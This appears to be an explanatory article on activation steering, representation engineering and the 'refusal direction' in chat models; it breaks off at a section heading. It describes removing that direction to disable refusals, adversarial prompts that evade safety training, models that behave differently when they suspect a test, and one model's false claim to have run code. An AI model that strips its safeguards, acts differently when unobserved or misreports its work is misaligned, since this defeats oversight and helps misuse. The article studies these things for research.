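# Activation steering and the refusal direction: what they show about how language models work

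## How adding a vector to a model's activations changes what it writes

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its weights or the prompt. Partway through the model's computation, a researcher adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's activations, which are the numbers it has just computed. The rest of the computation then runs as usual, but the resulting text is different. For example, one model continued the opening "I hate you because" with an insult, but wrote a declaration of love when a vector for love was added.

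Steering interests researchers partly because it can control a model without the compute that retraining takes. It also lets them test what a quantity inside the model does. If changing that quantity changes the text in a predictable way, that is evidence about its role. The best-known result of this kind, from 2024, is that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

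### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early steering work, has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

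Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then copies information from the heavily weighted ones. In "Mary gave the book to John because he", a head might copy information about John to "he". The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both parts read from and write to the residual stream, so a change made there at layer 6 can affect that layer and every later one.

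Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. How far an activation lies along that direction would then correspond to how strongly the concept is present. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces the idea to word-embedding models of the 2010s such as Word2Vec, which gave each word a fixed vector and supported arithmetic on meanings, including analogies. In a transformer, by contrast, a word's vector depends on its context and changes from layer to layer. Transformers may also use what researchers call superposition, representing far more concepts than they have dimensions, so that the directions must overlap.

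Mechanistic interpretability has the more demanding aim of finding the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the set of connected attention heads and other components that produce it, and working out what each one contributes. Steering needs only a direction that has the intended effect, so it can be done without knowing which components write to that direction or read from it.

### Activation addition, step by step

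*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest method for finding such a direction, called activation addition, or ActAdd.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
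3. Subtract the second set from the first. The difference is the steering vector (strictly, one vector for each token position).
4. Multiply it by a coefficient, which sets the strength.
5. Run the model on a new prompt, add the scaled vector to that prompt's first activations at the same layer, and let the computation continue.

In symbols, with *h* for the new prompt's activation, *h*₊ and *h*₋ for those of the contrasting prompts, and *c* for the coefficient:

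*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Suppose activations had two entries instead of 1,600. "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2), so the steering vector is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). With a coefficient of 2, it becomes (4, −2). If the new prompt's activation at that layer is (0, 1), adding the vector gives (4, −1), and every later layer computes from this result. A coefficient of −2 would give (−4, 3), which would push the output towards hate.

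The subtraction matters because it cancels much of what the two prompts share, such as being short English words at the start of a text. When Turner and colleagues used "Love" with only blank space as its opposite, the model continued to insult people. Earlier methods found steering vectors by optimisation, sometimes with a new search for every sentence. ActAdd needs two prompts and no training, although someone still has to choose the layer and the coefficient by trial. With a coefficient of 100, one pair of sentences about weddings made the model write about weddings in broken English.

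One test suggests that adding a steering vector does more than add a word to the prompt. It used a vector made from the pair "Anger" and "Calm", which makes completions angrier when taken from layer 20 and added back there. If the vector acted only as an extra word, the raw token vectors from the bottom of the network should work as well, but they had little or no effect when added at layer 20. Vectors from just before layer 2 worked some of the time. So the first twenty layers compute most of what makes the vector effective.

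### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The paper's running example is a wedding vector, made by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". Turner and colleagues added it to GPT-2-XL at different layers, one at a time, and counted how many completions of a neutral opening contained a wedding-related word. About 2% did without steering. With the vector, the share was already higher at the first layer, passed 90% at layer 6, and declined at later layers. One word is a lenient criterion for being on topic, but the vector's effect on perplexity supports the same conclusion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The vector cut GPT-2-XL's perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value on wedding-related sentences from the web and left it almost unchanged, at 0.994, on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence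 gave 0.890 on the related sentences but raised perplexity to 1.132 on the unrelated ones. This is further evidence against the hidden-word explanation, and it was also the paper's best case for steering over prompting. On a range of other topics, the gain in relevance was smaller, between 5 and 20%, and there was no gain for "art".

To test the effect on toxicity, the team took 1,000 prompts from a standard collection that tends to draw out abusive text, added a love-minus-hate vector, and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier. In OPT, a 2022 model from Meta, average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112. The text also became less fluent, with a perplexity-based measure of disfluency rising from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama-3, a newer model that was less toxic to begin with, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7. The reductions in toxicity were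 modest in both models.

Steering had a larger effect on sentiment, which was tested by having models continue a film review in the opposite mood. With steering, Llama-3 turned negative reviews positive 67% of the time, up from 42% without it, and positive reviews negative 27% of the time, up from 14%. Disfluency rose by roughly half in one direction and more than doubled in the other. The paper reports the best result to date for turning negative reviews positive, but it compares ActAdd on Llama-3 with the strongest rival, a decoding method called PREADD, on OPT. When both ran on OPT, ActAdd succeeded 56% of the time and PREADD 62%, though PREADD's text was about three times as disfluent.

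To check for side effects, the researchers added the wedding vector while the model completed 29,774 factual fill-in-the-blank sentences. They found a negligible change in how often the right answer appeared among the model's top guesses. The test covered one vector, at one strength, in one model from 2019. The researchers also say they tried different prompt pairs to get their showcase examples to work.

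All these results date from 2023 and 2024. According to a co-author's page, *activation addition*, the later version of the paper has a new title and more experiments, and now features Llama-3 prominently.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting did worse than ActAdd at reducing toxicity in OPT, and even made the model more toxic. But OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, and the comparison gives a different result on modern chat models, which have had a great deal of that training.

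*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set up the comparison that later studies keep returning to. The study asked two instruction-trained Google models (Gemma-2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters) to answer ordinary requests, and used each method to work one of 500 concepts into each answer. A language model then graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, whether the answer addressed the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any one gives zero overall, and grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The study also tested how well each method could detect a concept in existing text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

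| Method | What it changes | Steering score (0–2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | activations, through a small trained transformation | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | weights, through small trained additions | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, by adding a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | activations, by adding an untrained vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
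| Sparse autoencoder | activations, by adding one learned feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | activations, by adding a classifier's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Of the methods in the table, difference in means is the most similar to ActAdd. It takes the average activation over many texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. It detects concepts better than any other method tested but steers about a quarter as well as a prompt. The gap between detection and steering is even wider for the linear probe, a classifier trained on activations. A direction can therefore track a concept very well and still steer the output poorly. Steering more strongly does not solve this, because it made the answers less relevant to the request with every method.

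The sparse autoencoder, which performed poorly, is a second network that breaks activations into thousands of candidate features. In a reply to that result, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that its features come close to the LoRA score once a supervised procedure selects and labels them. They attribute much of the original failure to poor labels.

Better training also improved steering with a single added vector. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) learned the vector from pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. They trained it so that adding it would make the first answer more likely and erasing its direction would make the second more likely. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the score at layer 20 rose to 0.892, compared with 0.322 for difference in means and 1.075 for prompting. On a 27-billion-parameter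 model, the vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547.

To find out why a prompt steers a model so much better than a plain vector, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answer through the model with and without the steering instruction. Subtracting the activations gave the prompt's steering vector for each token. This vector was large on some tokens and close to zero on others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard on all of them. So they trained a small function to imitate the prompt by computing a separate coefficient for each token from that token's activation. Applied at every layer, this method scored higher than prompting on AxBench, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. *MetaSteer* (2026), which also adapts its intervention to the context, reports a score above prompting on the same benchmark.

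On a test of formatting instructions, whether steering or prompting did better depended on the model. Steering was slightly to moderately ahead on two of the four models, but on the larger Gemma, prompting reached 85.7% and the best form of steering 71.9%. Heyman and Vandeputte suspect that some instructions need more than one direction. Combining a prompt with a vector beat the prompt alone on all four models, but made the text less coherent on some of them.

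What goes into the score also matters. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including the token-by-token one, on 15 measures that include mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and truthfulness. On both of their Gemma models, any form of activation steering that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage on other measures. As of October 2026, then, the best steering methods can beat a prompt at inserting a concept, but only with more damage elsewhere. Steering does let a user adjust its strength numerically, for example by raising a coefficient by a tenth, which isn't possible with the wording of a prompt.

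How strongly a model can be steered depends on how much loss of general ability is acceptable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and short-sightedness about rewards. For each, he picked the strength that gave the largest effect while keeping the loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit, then tested it unchanged on fresh data. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings passed. With a limit of three points, 72.7% passed, and a limit of five points raised that only slightly. The behavioural effects carried over very well to new questions of the same type, but unevenly to free-form writing. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks.

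Steering also has side effects on safety-related behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025) counts 515 harmful and 343 beneficial changes in behaviours that the steering did not target. The harmful changes were also larger, making up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes.

### Why steering fails on some concepts and inputs

The effect of steering varies a good deal between behaviours and between inputs, which averages hide. Most studies of this variation use contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). It replaces ActAdd's single pair of prompts with many pairs of examples, averages the differences in their activations, and adds the result at every position after the user's prompt. Even so, some behaviours hardly respond, and when a behaviour does respond, the vector still shifts the model's output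 the wrong way on some inputs.

Braun looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the training examples. For 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, he measured how closely the difference in activations between each pair of positive and negative examples aligned with the average difference. Steering was reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions and unreliable when they scattered. Behaviours also steered better when the positive and negative examples formed two separate clusters along the steering direction. Seven ways of phrasing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, which suggests that a behaviour may not have a single steering direction.

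Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector μ, and the denominator is the total scatter within the positive and the negative examples. The toy vector (2, −1) has a squared length of 5. If the scatter adds up to 1, the ratio is 5 and the two groups are well separated, but if it adds up to 50, the ratio is 0.1 and the average difference describes few individual examples. Steerability here means how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises with the coefficient. The correlation between the ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. The correlation stayed about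 as strong after controlling for layer or dataset.

To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from many overlapping directions, one of which they set as the true one. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how well the computed vector lined up with the true direction, only weakly with how many other features were active, and not at all with how much the directions overlapped. One interpretation is that steering fails because the examples yield a bad estimate of a good direction. Braun interprets his similar findings differently. He suggests that the model may represent the unreliable behaviours in a curved or more complicated way that no single direction can capture. The artificial test can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that a true direction exists. Both studies are also correlational and rely on multiple-choice questions.

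Some failures come from bad estimates of the vector, because the same kind of vector works better when researchers take the activations from somewhere else. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text and the position from which they took activations. Text that already displays the behaviour, such as answers full of emoji, worked worst, with an average success rate of about 0.2, even though it is the intuitive choice. The last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the answer begins, gave a rate of 0.476. A vector seems to steer best when it captures what the model is about to write.

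A well-estimated vector can still fail on a particular input. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failure (30 to 90%, depending on the family of cases) occurs when the prompt's activation already points away from the concept. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not represent the concept for that prompt. If so, a better vector would not help. Another 10 to 27% occur where activations are so sensitive to small disturbances that steering has almost no consistent effect. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a more general explanation, in which concepts are still directions but they overlap, and the structure around them differs between inputs, so adding the same vector has different effects.

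The result also depends on how strongly the vector is added. Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the two effects. For the concepts studied, the direction carried most of the information about the concept, while the length affected how stable the text remained. At high strengths, a modest increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. A strength that suits one input can be too weak or too strong for another. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) therefore proposes checking the model's hidden states early in generation to predict whether steering will succeed.

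## Reading a concept in a model and controlling it

On AxBench, several methods detected a concept almost perfectly but steered it poorly. Representation engineering (RepE) treats reading a concept and controlling it as separate tasks. Reading a concept means finding a direction in the model's activations that tracks it. Controlling it means changing the activations along such a direction so that the model behaves differently. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out this programme and applied it to honesty, harmfulness, emotion, bias and several other topics. It also proposed four tests for whether a model uses a direction that a researcher has found.

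### Whole representations in place of circuits

RepE works with whole activation vectors rather than the neurons and connections that produce them. Zou and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to the Sherringtonian view in neuroscience (after the physiologist Charles Sherrington), in which cognition comes from neurons wired into specific circuits. They compare RepE to the Hopfieldian view (after the physicist John Hopfield), in which cognition comes from patterns of activity across large populations of neurons, and researchers can study these patterns without tracing each connection.

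Zou and colleagues argue for RepE partly on practical grounds, since finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work. They also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. That evidence is weaker than it looks, as a circuit with backup parts could also keep working after the same removal. They don't reject circuit research, and they compare the two fields to biology and chemistry, which study the same matter at different levels. Co-author Dan Hendrycks has since made a stronger case for working from the top down.

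### How to read a concept

The reading procedure is called linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. To find a direction for how happy a situation is, for example, a researcher would:

1. Put a set of short scenarios into a template that asks about the concept and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is".
2. Record the activation at the last token, just before the model answers.
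3. Pair up the scenarios, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and compute the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the reading vector, *v*.
4. Score a new scenario by the dot product *h* · *v*, where *h* is its activation. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.)

For a behaviour such as honesty, the researcher uses a template to instruct the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and records its activations throughout the response.

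The principal component works on pairs without labels. Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 1), (−4, 0), (5, −1) and (−5, 0), because the happier scenario happens to come first in two pairs and second in the other two. The average difference is (0, 0), which gives no direction. But the differences vary almost entirely along the first axis, so the first principal component is nearly (1, 0). A few labelled examples then show which end of that axis means "happy" and which layer gives the best readings.

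Zou and colleagues report that between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough, but the method is sensitive to its setup. Feeding in the scenarios without the template greatly reduced accuracy. With very few examples, the component sometimes captured a superficial feature that happened to differ between them.

### Three ways to control it

Once they have a vector, Zou and colleagues change activations in three ways. The table shows each applied to two activations, with *v* = (1, 0) and the strength coefficient omitted.

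| Operation | Formula | (3, 4) becomes | (−3, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | *h*′ = *h* + *v* | (4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Conditional adding | *h*′ = *h* + sign(*h* · *v*) *v* | (4, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Removing by projection | *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v* | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Plain adding pushes every activation the same way. Conditional adding pushes each activation further toward the side of zero it already falls on, so it strengthens whatever distinction is already present in the activations. Removing a direction sets the part of the activation that lies along it to zero. If the activation is (3, 4) and the direction *v* is (1, 0), their dot product is 3 and the squared length of *v* is 1, so the operation subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4).

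A reading vector is the same for every input, and ActAdd also computes its vector once and reuses it. To get a contrast vector, the researcher runs each input twice, with opposite instructions, and subtracts the activations, so the vector varies with the input. Contrast vectors steer better than reading vectors but need more than three times the usual computation. Researchers can also train small additions to the model's weights that reproduce the effect with almost no extra computation when the model runs.

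All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, finds much stronger evidence that some concepts are represented linearly than that all are.

### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction:

1. Correlation: the direction predicts the concept on new examples.
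2. Manipulation: strengthening or weakening activity along the direction changes the model's behaviour, which is evidence of a causal effect.
3. Termination: removing the direction makes the model worse at the task, which is evidence that the direction is necessary.
4. Recovery: after the researcher removes the concept completely, restoring this direction alone brings the ability back, which is evidence that the direction is sufficient.

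An experiment on utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, shows how results on these tests can differ. The team took pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, and used five methods to compute directions from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. For correlation, they measured how well each direction classified new scenarios. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then checked whether adding the direction produced the more positive continuation. For termination, they removed the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

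Logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, gave the most accurate direction, but adding or subtracting that direction hardly changed what the model wrote. A classifier can rely on any difference that separates the two groups, including one that has no effect on later layers. The difference between "Love" and "Hate", computed much as in ActAdd, classified and steered well, but removing it did not noticeably worsen the model's judgments of the scenarios, so the model did not need it for them. The difference in means performed best across all three tests, and the first principal component also did well on each.

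The experiment had no recovery test, so it provides no evidence that any of the directions is sufficient. The manipulation test is also indirect, because a sentiment classifier may respond to cheerful wording as well as to a pleasant outcome. Still, the result for logistic regression agrees with the linear probe's later results on AxBench. Relatively few papers have set out to check RepE methods this way. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 87 papers, of which 60 mainly propose improvements, 22 mainly apply the methods to a problem, and 3 aim to evaluate them.

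### Honesty on TruthfulQA

The honesty experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the standard multiple-choice version, the model's answer is whichever option it gives the highest probability. Zou and colleagues contrasted the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" to steer towards honesty.

| Method of control | Llama-2-Chat-7B (% correct) | Llama-2-Chat-13B (% correct) |
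|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd (a variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Trained weight additions | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Telling the models to be truthful did not raise their score on this test, but amplifying the difference between two prompts did. On AxBench, by contrast, prompting beat most forms of steering.

Reading gave a similar improvement without changing the models. When the team scored each option by its position along a truthfulness direction rather than by its probability, accuracy was 55 to 59% for the smaller model and 50 to 54% for the larger, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The team concluded that the models often represent the right answer but give a wrong one, and called this dishonesty.

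The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The standard score measures probability, and a misconception may get a high probability simply because people often write it. The larger model also reached 50.3% when the researchers asked it to rate how truthful each option was, so asking the model gave much of the same information as reading the direction.

The lie detector that Zou and colleagues built from an honesty direction has a similar problem. It responded to false statements, but also to passages in which the model only discussed the consequences of lying. An immorality indicator activated on the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Both directions seem to track the topic as well as the behaviour, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates using them as detectors.

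### Harmfulness under attack

Reading a concept can also help explain why a model fails. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, usually refuses harmful requests, but an adversarial prompt (text written or computed to get around a model's safety training) can make it comply. Zou and colleagues tested whether such prompts work by making the model represent the request as harmless. They computed a harmfulness direction from 64 harmful and 64 benign requests, then used it to classify new requests with adversarial text attached. One kind of adversarial text made the model comply about half the time and another nearly always, yet the classification stayed over 90% accurate with both. The model still represented the requests as harmful when it complied, so something else must have stopped it from refusing. Later work found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which fits this result.

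The team then used the reading as a defence. Plain adding could make every request look harmful, so they used conditional adding to exaggerate the model's own assessment. They tested it on 500 new requests, half of them harmful. Under the more effective attack, conditional adding raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 16% to 83%, but lowered the share of benign requests that it followed from 98% to 92%. Plain adding did nearly as well, with 81% of harmful requests refused and 92% of benign ones followed. Under the weaker attack, plain adding raised refusals of harmful requests to only 78%, compared with 84% for conditional adding. When there was no attack, conditional adding left refusals of harmful requests at 99% but reduced the share of benign requests followed from 94% to 88%.

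This is better evidence than the accuracy figure alone, because changing activity along the direction changed the refusals. But it comes from a 2023 model tested against two fixed attacks, which the attacker had not adapted to the defence.

### Persona vectors and laboratory testing

In July 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to character traits, using what they called persona vectors. The user supplies only a plain-language description of a trait, and an automated procedure generates contrasting responses and takes the difference in means between the two groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two uses, which correspond to reading and control in RepE. Developers can read the vector to monitor a trait or subtract it to suppress the trait, and suppression may help when further training has unintentionally changed a model's character.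 Later researchers combined such vectors arithmetically, using ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions.

Laboratories have also begun to steer their own models in pre-release testing. The AI company Anthropic first used tools from mechanistic interpretability in its pre-release evaluations in September 2025, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. One reason was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, recounts that Anthropic's researchers had found the model becoming increasingly aware of evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass the test and misbehave afterwards. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking the model what it suspects is a poor check, because the question can reveal the test. The study found that linear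 probes could instead detect this awareness from the model's activations.

Researchers can also use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, then see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model, and limited effects elsewhere. The model might therefore be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the model would also suspect a test when it encountered misuse in real use, and suppressing the suspicion would remove a real safeguard. Mowshowitz also notes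 that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on awareness that it did not mention, so steering may have suppressed the model's remarks about being tested more than its awareness of it.

Results varied across the next models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, reports that suppressing awareness in Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In Claude Opus 4.7, tested later that month, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier model.

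Emotion vectors had less intuitive effects. *White-Box Interpretability*, by the same summariser, reports that steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions reduced them. In 2023, Zou and colleagues similarly found that a happiness vector made Llama-2-Chat-13B comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused, while a sadness vector did not. A vector's label describes the examples used to derive it, and doesn't reliably predict all of the vector's effects.

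In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use steering as a safeguard in a released product. In a narrow set of cases, it would steer the model, without telling the user, to keep it from helping develop rival frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that, after heavy criticism, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours and visibly switched such users to a weaker model.

More recent testing has relied more on reading concepts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a tool that turns an activation into a plain-language description. In one case, an early version of the model claimed that a game strategy had won "in my runs", though it could not run code. The tool's output at those words included "never actually ran it in the session".

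In audits of the next model, Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changes the model's behaviour. On Zou and colleagues' scheme, the 43% is evidence of correlation, and answering the objection would take a manipulation test like the one on Opus 4.6.

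## What it means that one direction mediates refusal

The Vicuna experiment left open what makes a chat model refuse, if representing a request as harmful is not enough. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported a candidate, a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. These results do not establish whether other directions have the same effects, what the direction represents, or what else refusal depends on.

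### Finding the direction and testing it

Arditi and colleagues computed the direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. They used the activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer, so each layer and token position gave a candidate. They chose among the candidates by their effect on the model rather than by their meaning, keeping the one that best controlled refusal on separate requests while changing little else.

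Suppose activations have two entries. If the harmful requests average (6, 2) and the harmless ones average (2, 2), the difference-in-means vector is (4, 0). One harmless request asks for three benefits of yoga for physical health. If its activation is (1, 3), adding the vector gives (5, 3), which is closer to the harmful average than the harmless one. Gemma 7B normally answers this request with a list that includes flexibility and less back pain. With the vector added, it refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The vector may have changed how the model assessed the request, or it may only have made the model start a refusal and then produce a reason for it.

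The main tests used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One score counted answers as refusals if they contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Such phrases don't show whether an answer is coherent or harmful, so a second model, Llama Guard 2, also classified the answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Anyone with access to a model's weights can edit them to make the removal permanent.

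Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments include the termination and manipulation tests from the scheme that Zou and colleagues proposed, but not the recovery test, which is the scheme's test of sufficiency.

Removing the refusal direction had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies resemble questions the models would refuse.

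"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its result as an existence proof and notes that better ways of finding the direction probably exist. It also notes that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that every measure of coherence it uses has flaws. The most important limit is that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. The direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

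### Whether there is only one

Other directions can have the same effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation, rather than averaged activations, to find vectors that cause refusal when added, stop it when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Across seven models, removing the best single direction they found lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than removing the difference in means. Part of the earlier drop therefore came from the imprecision of the difference in means.

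They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every blend of a few basis directions in which none has a negative weight:

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The tests used 256 directions drawn at random from each cone. The weakest of these became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

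A toy model shows how a cone can arise. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's two entries sum to more than 5. It refuses a harmful request at (3, 3) and answers a harmless one at (1, 1). Removing the first entry's direction turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), which sums to 3, so the model stops refusing. Adding 4 to the first entry turns (1, 1) into (5, 1), which sums to 6, so the model refuses. The first entry's direction therefore passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, and so do the second entry's direction and any combination of the two with no negative weights. Yet the model decides whether to refuse from a single sum. So a cone is evidence that the refusal direction isn't unique, but not that a model has several mechanisms for refusing.

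To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether directions affect one another. Removing one of two directions at right angles doesn't immediately change the other, but later layers can mix them, and the team found that the other direction became weaker in those layers. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the other equally strong at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this requirement and still affected refusal far more than a random direction did, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction.

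Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence for several directions is stronger than the evidence for several mechanisms, because directions that don't affect each other could still feed into the same later step, as the two entries do in the toy model. They also optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

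Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned hate speech or help with crime, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model lacked the means to fulfill, or that treated it as human. Another kind was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

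Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Between pairs of these directions it was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and for a few pairs it was close to 0. Despite these differences, steering along almost any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92%, both for requests that the model should refuse and for harmless ones. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on the refusal rate in Qwen 7B.

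The directions differed more in the style of refusal than in its rate. The one for requests that treat the model as human produced answers about not being human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoder features. The 11 kinds share a core of features, which would account for the similar refusal rates, and each also has more specialised features that shape the wording.

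Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one did. With a direction computed from safety refusals removed, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. On a test that pooled all the kinds, no single category's direction reversed more than 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1%. One direction can therefore control most kinds of refusal if the examples used to compute it cover them. Arditi and colleagues used only harmful requests to compute and test theirs, so their result doesn't extend to refusals in general.

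### Whether the direction represents refusal or harm

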